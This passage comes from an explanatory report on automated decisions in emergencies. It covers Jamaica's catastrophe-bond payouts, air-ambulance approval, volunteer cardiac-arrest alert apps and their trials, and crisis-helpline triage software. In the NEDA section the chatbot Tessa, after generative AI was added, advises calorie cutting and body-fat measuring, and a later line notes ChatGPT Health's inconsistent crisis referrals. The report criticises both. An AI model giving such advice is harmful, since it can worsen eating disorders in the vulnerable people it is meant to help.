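| | Beryl (2024) | Melissa (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Central pressure | About 959 millibars at its closest | 892 millibars at its peak |
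| Estimated cost to Jamaica | About $200 million | $12.23 billion |
| Payout from the bond | Nothing | $150 million |
| Payout from CCRIF | $26.6 million | $91.9 million |

Basis risk is the gap between the payout a trigger produces and the policyholder's actual loss, and critics treated Beryl as an example. All of Jamaica had been declared a disaster area, but its catastrophe bond did not pay out. Bretton Woods Project's *Jamaica's World Bank-brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay* (2024) contrasts this with investors' returns of about 15% on such bonds.

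Meenan disagrees, for good reasons. The bond was meant for losses that Jamaica would expect about once in 42 years, whereas Beryl was roughly the fifth most costly storm in 25 years. Jamaica's other arrangements, including a $207 million line of credit, could cover the government's costs. But the 15-kilometre margin also shows how crude the trigger is near its limit. If Beryl had passed slightly further north, Jamaica would have received $45 million, even if the damage had still been well below the level the bond was designed for. Basis risk includes such undeserved payouts as well as missing ones.

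Melissa shows that the rule's advantage is speed. CCRIF paid a first $8 million on 3 November, six days after landfall, according to Insurance Journal's *Jamaica to Get 2nd Parametric Insurance Payout for Excess Rainfall* (2025). *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid* (You) reports that the bond's independent calculation agent confirmed the full $150 million payout nine days after landfall, and that Jamaica had the money by December. The team that estimated the total loss did not arrive until 24 November. The trigger worked, but Jamaica had bought far less cover than a storm like Melissa required. The $150 million covered only about 1% of the total loss, or 6% of the public sector's share.

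Jamaica then bought more cover. The new bond provides $200 million over four years and has a 3.86% chance of paying something in a given year, according to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026). The chance for the 2024 bond was 2.34%, but a different company modelled that risk, so the two figures may not be fully comparable. At a risk margin of 6.75%, the new cover costs about $13.5 million a year, which is a high price for an average expected payout of about $5 million, but the money arrives quickly and without a dispute.

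This kind of automatic decision is more acceptable than a refusal by damage-rating software, partly because anyone with the contract can check its limits against public storm data, while Ruth can't recalculate a model's rating of her roof. Jamaica also knew the limits in advance and had other funds for smaller storms. A family usually has only one home policy.

### Approving a medical evacuation

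Travel insurance usually covers an air ambulance only if the insurer's assistance company approves it first. An assistance company runs a call centre with nurses and doctors, and arranges care and transport for the insurer's customers. When a patient or hospital calls, a nurse collects the medical details, and one of the company's doctors talks to the treating doctor. They consider whether the local hospital can provide the care needed, whether the patient is fit to fly, and where the patient should go. The insurer separately checks whether the policy covers the illness. The assistance company guarantees payment to the aircraft operator only after both the medical review and the policy check.

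Suppose Ruth has a heart attack on a small island. The clinic gives her a drug to dissolve the clot but has no way to open the artery if the drug fails. The assistance company's doctor agrees that she should fly to a larger hospital. The insurer then spends six hours checking whether her earlier chest pain was a heart condition she should have declared. Her heart muscle may die during those hours, and compensation will not restore it. Her family could pay for the flight and claim the money back, but an international air ambulance can cost from tens of thousands of dollars to more than $200,000, and many policies don't reimburse flights the company did not approve.

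An insurer's own costs are a poor guide to how certain it should be before approving an evacuation. Suppose an evacuation flight costs $100,000 and raises the survival chances of a patient who needs it by 5 percentage points. US transport officials value preventing one death at about $13 million, so the flight is worth about $650,000 to that patient. The insurer should then approve the flight if the chance that the patient needs it is above about 15%. An insurer that counts only its own money would demand much more certainty.

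Wrongly approving a flight can also kill a patient. Air trapped in the chest expands as a plane climbs, and an unstable patient may get worse in the air, where nobody can operate. Software that approved every doubtful flight would therefore be unsafe, though doing the same with roof claims would only cost money. The software could also rely on outdated information. Melissa put Black River Hospital completely out of service, so a program using the previous week's list of hospitals might have judged that a patient there needed no transfer.

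Checking insurance cover suits automation much better than deciding whether a patient should fly. Software could confirm within seconds that a policy is in force and guarantee payment, while a doctor makes the medical decision. If cover is in doubt, the insurer could pay for the flight first and dispute the bill later. A deadline after which the insurer has to pay would also help, like the one-hour rule for Medicare Advantage plans.

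Policies generally state who must authorise a flight, but not what software those people use. An employer buying cover for its staff should therefore ask the company whether a program can approve or refuse an evacuation, or delay one by placing it low in a queue. It should also ask how long the company's doctors take to answer at night.

### What a later payment can repair

| Decision | What later payment can repair after a wrong refusal | What software could reasonably decide alone |
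|---|---|---|
| Storm claim | Most of the loss, unless rain has ruined the house or the owner has had to sell it | Payment, but not refusal |
| Parametric cover | Usually nothing, because the contract owes nothing if the trigger is not met | The whole payout, if the buyer understands the basis risk and has other funds |
| Medical evacuation | The bill, but not the injury | That the policy will pay, but not whether the patient flies |

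Insurers may object that reviewing refusals by hand would slow down payments for everyone else. In a hypothetical example, a storm produces 10,000 claims, and the insurer's adjusters can decide 200 a day. Without software, the last family waits 50 days. Software could pay 8,000 of the claims at once, but it would refuse 1,000 and leave the other 1,000 undecided.

If the software may refuse claims, adjusters handle only the 1,000 uncertain ones and finish in 5 days, compared with 10 days if they must also review the 1,000 proposed refusals. The 8,000 families get their money immediately in both cases. If one in ten of the proposed refusals is wrong, the extra five days of work could spare 100 families a wrongful denial, provided that the adjusters judge each claim for themselves. Nearly all the speed comes from automatic payment, so the insurer gains little by also automating refusals.

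An insurer could also borrow an idea from parametric cover and pay a small advance to every policyholder whose home was exposed to winds above a set speed. Families could then buy a tarpaulin or a week in a hotel before anyone had assessed their claim. The insurer would pay some people with undamaged roofs and miss some with serious damage, but an adjuster could correct both errors in the final settlement. An assistance company has no similar stopgap for a patient waiting for an aircraft, so it needs enough doctors on duty to answer quickly. It can afford them more easily than a home insurer can afford adjusters for a hurricane, because it seldom has thousands of patients waiting at once.

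## Volunteer responders and crisis helplines

An assistance company can hire more doctors if its patients wait too long, but a volunteer network depends on whoever is nearby and willing to help. False alarms are especially harmful to such a network, because a volunteer who leaves dinner three times for someone who has only fainted may ignore the fourth alert.

### How the apps alert volunteers

PulsePoint, GoodSAM and HeartRunner are phone apps that alert volunteers when someone nearby may be in cardiac arrest. All three depend on an emergency call, but they give dispatchers different amounts of control.

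PulsePoint, which covers more than 5,300 American communities, sends alerts without anyone's approval, and 911 call-takers influence them only through the codes they enter. Brooks, Tallon and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol for a parallel-group, superiority randomized controlled trial*, describe how the software reads these codes and, if one indicates a suspected cardiac arrest in a public place, alerts users within about 400 metres. The alarm sounds even on a muted phone, unless the user has opted out, and the app then shows a map of nearby defibrillators.

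In Britain, GoodSAM alerts volunteers once a call handler diagnoses a cardiac arrest (Smith, Griffiths and colleagues, 2020, *Identifying and overcoming barriers to automated external defibrillator use*). Volunteers can start CPR, use a public defibrillator, or both. New Zealand's ambulance service first alerts three volunteers through GoodSAM, then three more every minute until someone accepts or ten minutes have passed.

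A dispatcher has to press a button to activate the Danish app HeartRunner. In its first year, it alerted volunteers within 1.8 kilometres, according to *Smartphone Activation of Citizen Responders to Facilitate Defibrillation in Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. The app told the first volunteer to start CPR and the others to fetch defibrillators (American College of Cardiology's *Citizen Responders and Bystander Defibrillation* (2020)).

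Hildebrandt (2026), in *Study reveals major differences in emergency dispatch of community first responders*, reports that dispatchers in the Copenhagen region alerted volunteers to only 2,486 of the 4,320 cardiac arrests that met the criteria. Dispatchers may have had good reasons in some cases, such as an ambulance that was already close. But among patients over 80, they alerted volunteers for 59.3% of men and 45.5% of women. The researchers suspect that dispatchers take longer to recognise cardiac arrest in women, who more often have shortness of breath beforehand than chest pain.

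An automatic trigger would remove the hesitation, but it could not correct a failure to recognise the arrest, and it could send volunteers into danger. *Smartphone-based alert of community first responders* (Marks, Metelmann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 35 volunteer systems and found that 31 sent alerts only through a dispatch centre. It also cites a study in which an automatic algorithm was poor at identifying cardiac arrests. A reasonable compromise is to send the alert as soon as a dispatcher codes the call as a cardiac arrest, and let the dispatcher cancel it. Volunteers would then come even if the dispatcher was too busy to do anything more.

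None of these three apps would normally wake the off-duty nurse near Ruth while Ruth is still conscious. If her heart stopped, PulsePoint would alert the nurse only if the county let qualified volunteers enter private homes. Counties that don't allow this exclude many patients, since 81% of the cardiac arrests in one Danish and Swedish study of volunteers happened at home.

### Three randomised trials

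In the first Swedish trial, in Stockholm in 2012 and 2013, a computer located CPR-trained volunteers within 500 metres of a suspected cardiac arrest and alerted them in a random half of cases. Bystanders gave CPR before the ambulance arrived in 62% of the arrests with an alert and 48% of those without one, according to Healio's *CPR before EMS arrival beneficial; cellphone dispatch of laypersons effective* (2015). Survival after a month did not differ significantly between the two groups, according to the review *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* by Pagnoni, Bolognesi and colleagues (2026).

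The second trial tested whether volunteers should fetch a defibrillator on the way. *Effect of Smartphone Dispatch of Volunteer Responders on Automated External Defibrillators* (2023) covers 947 cardiac arrests in two Swedish regions. The app alerted volunteers in every case. In one group of cases it sent them to the nearest public defibrillator first, and in the other it sent them straight to the patient. Someone attached a defibrillator to 13.2% of patients in the first group and 9.5% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance (P = .08). Only 31% of volunteers followed their instructions, so the trial is weak evidence of what would happen if they all did.

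The largest trial, of HeartRunner, reported results in August 2026. It randomised emergency calls in the Copenhagen region and analysed 2,060 suspected cardiac arrests, according to the European Society of Cardiology (2026). Where volunteers were three to nine minutes away, alerts raised the share of patients who got bystander CPR from 75% to 86%, and the share who got a shock from 6% to 14%. Survival after 30 days was 13% with alerts and 14% without. Where volunteers were less than three minutes away, survival was 15% with alerts and 17% without. Neither difference in survival was statistically significant.

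The result doesn't rule out a small benefit. With alerts, 8 more patients in every 100 received a shock. If the shock saved a quarter of them, survival would rise by 2 percentage points, which a trial of this size could easily miss. Fredrik Folke, who led the trial, points out that ambulances there arrive in only about seven minutes, so volunteers have little time to make a difference. Alerts may do more good in rural areas, but no trial has shown this yet.

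Registry studies differ on whether volunteer responders are linked with better survival. In London and the East Midlands, patients had about three times the odds of survival if a GoodSAM volunteer accepted the alert. But volunteers accepted in only 1.3% and 5.4% of cardiac arrests, respectively, and those patients may have had the best chances anyway. An Australian study, *Smartphone-activated volunteer responders and survival*, also found better survival when volunteers arrived before paramedics. In Switzerland, *What is the effect of volunteer community responders network* (Pugnale, Galofaro and colleagues, 2025) found more CPR and defibrillator use but no independent link with survival.

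*Rapid action by bystanders plays a crucial role in cardiac arrest* (Hansen, 2026) reports on a Danish registry study of 21,413 patients that compared survival by who first gave chest compressions. Survival was the same whether volunteers (or other first responders) or ambulance crews started compressions, but about 2.5 times as high when a bystander did. People who collapse in front of others tend to do better for other reasons too, so CPR doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, the HeartRunner trial supports the more cautious registry findings. A county with fast ambulances might save more lives by coaching callers through CPR than by recruiting volunteers.

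A North American trial of the PulsePoint app had enrolled 288 of its planned 340 patients by May 2025. The trial's main outcome is whether a bystander attempts resuscitation, and the trial is too small to show whether the app saves lives.

### How false alarms reduce the next response

Hwang, Meyer and colleagues (2025) report in *Impact of a 9-1-1-Integrated Mobile App on Bystander CPR* that only 95 of 225 PulsePoint alerts (42%) in Alachua County, Florida, were for real cardiac arrests. Most of the others were for overdoses, fainting, seizures, confusion or drunkenness. The PulsePoint trial in Columbus, Ohio, initially included "Unconscious Person" among the codes that triggered alerts, but the researchers dropped it because so few of those patients were in cardiac arrest.

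Most alerts to volunteer responders already go unanswered. Van den Berg, Henderson and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of phased alerting of community first responders for cardiac arrest*, analysed 29,307 GoodSAM alerts in New Zealand. Volunteers never saw 55% of the alerts, accepted 18%, and reached the patient in 6%. Some volunteers are away from their phones or have switched them off, according to *Predictive Dispatch of Volunteer First Responders*.

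The following example is invented. Ruth's county has 100 cardiac arrests a year, spread evenly over 10 districts with 10 volunteers each. Every volunteer has a 20% chance of answering the first alert, and each false alarm cuts that chance by a tenth, to 18%, then 16.2% and so on. If each volunteer answers with probability a, the chance that at least one of the 10 answers is:

1 − (1 − a)¹⁰

The county can use a strict trigger, which detects 80 of the 100 cardiac arrests and raises 20 false alarms a year, or a broad one, which detects 95 and raises 100 false alarms.

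| | Strict trigger | Broad trigger |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per district in the first year | 2 | 10 |
| Chance that a volunteer answers, at the start | 89% | 89% |
| Chance that a volunteer answers, after a year | 83% | 51% |
| Arrests answered per year, at the starting rate | 71 | 85 |
| Arrests answered per year, at the later rate | 66 | 49 |

The broad trigger looks better in a short pilot but is much worse a year later. How quickly it gets worse in practice is uncertain, because a real rescue or a thank-you message might restore a volunteer's willingness to respond. A network can measure this by tracking how often each volunteer answers after a false alarm.

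Networks can also send fewer alerts for each emergency. In a simulation by van den Berg and colleagues with 30 volunteers within a kilometre of the patient, alerting volunteers in batches of three, as New Zealand does, led to 189 survivors a year. Alerting seven and replacing each one who declined led to 200, with slightly fewer alerts. Alerting all 30 led to 231, but more than four unneeded volunteers turned up each time. The simulation assumes that frequent alerts don't make volunteers less likely to accept, which is the harm that limiting alerts is meant to prevent. It also estimates 98 survivors without volunteers, so even alerting in batches of three nearly doubles survival. The HeartRunner trial found nothing close to that increase. The simulated ambulances take 13 minutes, which may explain part of the gap.

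### Risks to the volunteers

The HeartRunner trial raised no safety concerns, but HeartRunner does not send volunteers to crime scenes, suicides, fires or traffic accidents. Five of the 35 systems that Marks and colleagues surveyed exclude no type of scene, so the trial's result may not apply to them. Brooks and colleagues are monitoring their trial for injuries, violence, theft and crowds that get in the paramedics' way. Volunteers could also crash while hurrying to a patient.

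Volunteers are probably distressed more often than they are injured. In about a quarter of the real cardiac arrests in Alachua County, the person was obviously dead, so a volunteer might find a body and a grieving family. According to Pagnoni and colleagues, the psychological effect is limited on average but greater for volunteers who are young, are untrained or give CPR themselves. The Australian study recommends safeguards, particularly for volunteers who arrive after the paramedics, since they may see something terrible and have little chance to help. An app could spare many of them this by cancelling the alert once the ambulance arrives.

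A network should count these harms as consequences of a false alarm when it sets its action threshold. A hospital can offer a shaken nurse paid leave and counselling, but a volunteer may go home to an empty house, so someone from the network should ring each volunteer the next day.

### How Crisis Text Line orders its queue

Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose trained volunteers answer texts from people in distress. Its software estimates each texter's risk of suicide from their first messages and moves those at highest risk to the front of the queue. The charity found that the word "ibuprofen" predicted a need for the emergency services much better than "suicide" did, presumably because it can mean that the texter has chosen a method.

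The software makes a triage decision on its own, because nobody approves the order of the queue, but people make the later decisions. *Text Psychometrics*, a study that used the charity's conversations, describes how a volunteer asks about suicidal thoughts, then about a plan, then about access to the means, and finally about any intent to act within 48 hours. If the risk is high, the volunteer brings in a supervisor, who may call the emergency services if the texter is in immediate danger and cannot agree on a plan to stay safe.

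Crisis Text Line has said that its software identifies 86% of texters at severe, imminent risk from their first messages. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how many other texters the software wrongly identifies as being at such risk.

Independent evidence about such software is limited. *Text Psychometrics* trained models to distinguish texters who had suicidal thoughts but no plan from those for whom a supervisor had called the emergency services. Half of the training cases were emergencies, compared with 9% of the test cases. Balancing the training data helps a model learn to recognise emergencies, but it will usually overestimate their probability in real use unless someone recalibrates it. In *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*, Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues (2023) found that a neural network missed fewer at-risk clients of a regional text service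 than a simpler method based on word counts. They also read the conversations that the network had got wrong, a check that a small helpline could do too.

### The eating disorder chatbot

In March 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, told its helpline staff, who had recently voted to form a union, that the helpline would close. NEDA said that more callers were in crisis than its volunteers could safely handle, and that this exposed it to legal liability. NPR reported that the helpline had a handful of paid staff and about 200 volunteers, and served nearly 70,000 people and families a year. NEDA planned to keep offering a chatbot called Tessa, though it denied that Tessa was a replacement.

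Researchers designed the chatbot Tessa to deliver a prevention course using answers written in advance. In a randomised trial of 700 women at risk of an eating disorder, concern about weight and shape fell somewhat more among those who used Tessa than among those on a waiting list. This was good evidence by the standards of mental health apps.

In late May 2023, days before the helpline was due to close, the activist Sharon Maxwell reported that Tessa had suggested eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than the body uses and measuring body fat with callipers. Such advice can make an eating disorder worse, and NEDA took Tessa offline. Cass, the company that ran the software, had added generative AI to it in 2022. Cass's chief executive told NPR that NEDA's contract covered the change, while NEDA said that nobody had told it about the change and that it would not have agreed.

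The trial's results therefore applied to a product that the public was no longer using. NEDA's chief executive said that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa without anyone noticing this kind of advice, but that proves little unless somebody was reading the conversations. NEDA could have found the problem with little effort by sending nightly test messages such as "How do I lose weight?"

Since then, published work on AI for helplines has mostly concerned sorting messages, supporting counsellors and training them with simulated callers. There is little public sign that any large crisis line has handed whole conversations to AI. But sorting is still a decision that can affect who gets help. *Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage* describes software that labels each post on the Australian youth forum ReachOut green, amber, red or crisis. Moderators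 can leave green posts to other users, so a crisis wrongly labelled green may get no professional attention.

### Alerts from AI companies

Many people now tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts instead of calling a helpline. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* says ChatGPT may encourage these users to contact emergency services, a helpline or someone they trust. The Trusted Contact feature also lets users name someone in advance for OpenAI to alert.

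When software flags a ChatGPT conversation that suggests a serious risk of self-harm, trained staff review it before an alert goes out. OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour, according to IT Brief New Zealand. The alert is a short message to the user's contact saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way, and it includes none of the conversation. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT adds mental health safety feature* notes that the feature does not replace emergency care. An hour is too long for someone who has already taken an overdose. But a wrong alert reveals something very private and can't be taken back, so there is good reason for a person to check it first. Facebook has used a similar design since 2017, in which software flags posts and staff decide whether to call the emergency services.

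Some watches call the emergency services automatically. Google's Pixel Watch 3 checks for a loss of pulse, sounds an alarm and places the call if the wearer does not respond. In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, Google researchers reported that it detected about 67% of simulated pulse losses and made one unnecessary emergency call per 21.7 years of wear. At that rate, a million wearers would generate about 126 unnecessary calls a day. The strongest argument for the watch is that a person whose heart stops while alone cannot call anyone, so a watch that misses a third of cases is still better than no call at all.

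### Little money and uneven legal protection

Volunteer networks and helplines have fewer safeguards than hospitals. Of the 35 alert systems in the survey, 24 require some training in basic life support, and several require none. Testing is also hard to pay for. Brooks and colleagues cut their planned sample from 522 patients to 340, partly for lack of money, and had no budget to promote the app they were testing. Their Canadian site had to wait months for the PulsePoint Foundation to write software to distinguish public places from private ones. A charity that depends on one vendor may be unable to inspect the software, change it or switch vendors.

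Every American state has a Good Samaritan law, which generally protects people who give emergency help in good faith and without pay, unless they are grossly negligent. The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 also protects unpaid volunteers for charities and public bodies against claims of ordinary negligence. It does not cover harm they cause while driving, and it does not protect the organisations they volunteer for.

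If the nurse breaks one of Ruth's ribs during CPR, the nurse is very probably safe from a lawsuit. If the nurse hits a cyclist on the way, the federal act does not cover the accident. If the software sends the nurse to the wrong street and Ruth dies, her family could try to sue the network or the vendor. Legislators wrote Good Samaritan laws for people who stop to help, and it is doubtful that these laws cover a company whose program chose whom to alert. Like a hospital, a network should settle these liability questions with both insurers in advance and tell volunteers the answers.

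Fear of lawsuits can also prevent testing. Toronto, Oshawa and Winnipeg dropped out of the PulsePoint trial over legal worries about randomising patients and sharing their data. Meanwhile, the app spread to thousands of communities without a trial.

Crisis helplines often have no regulator. Licensing boards discipline nurses and doctors but have no power over a charity's chatbot or the volunteers who answer its texts. A 2025 Illinois law bars AI from providing therapy but exempts peer support, which is how many helplines would describe their work.

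### When the alternative is no answer

In 2020 the main American suicide lifeline could respond to only about 30% of online chats and 56% of texts, according to *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*. The lifeline, now called 988, has since received far more money and answers a much larger share of these messages, but many smaller helplines still cannot keep up with demand.

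Suppose a helpline gets 1,000 chats in a week and can answer 300. Fifty come from people at severe risk. If volunteers answer in order of arrival, they reach about 15 of the 50. Now suppose software flags 86% of the people at severe risk and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Volunteers answer the roughly 91 flagged chats first and use their remaining time for the rest. They reach about 45 of the 50, three times as many, without extra staff.

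For the seven people the software misses, the chance of an answer falls from 30% to about 23%, because others have moved ahead of them. If they are mostly people who write in dialect or in a second language, the helpline has made its service less fair while helping more people overall. It can limit this unfairness by reserving some of its volunteers' time for chats picked at random, which would also show how many emergencies the software misses.

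The telehealth company in the same study used software to flag possible crisis messages for its staff. The typical wait before a crisis specialist saw such a message fell from about nine hours to between 8 and 13 minutes. The study only compared waits before and after the software was introduced, but few other changes could plausibly explain so large a drop. A third of the flagged messages were false alarms, each of which took a specialist a few minutes.

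Letting a chatbot hold the conversation is riskier, as ChatGPT Health's inconsistent referrals to a suicide crisis line suggest. It may still be worthwhile for someone who would otherwise get no reply, if the chatbot says it is a machine, keeps the person's place in the queue and passes any mention of suicide to a volunteer at once. But the helpline has to be sure that nobody would have answered. NEDA's callers could talk to about 200 volunteers until NEDA decided to close the line, so for them Tessa should be compared with a volunteer rather than with no reply.
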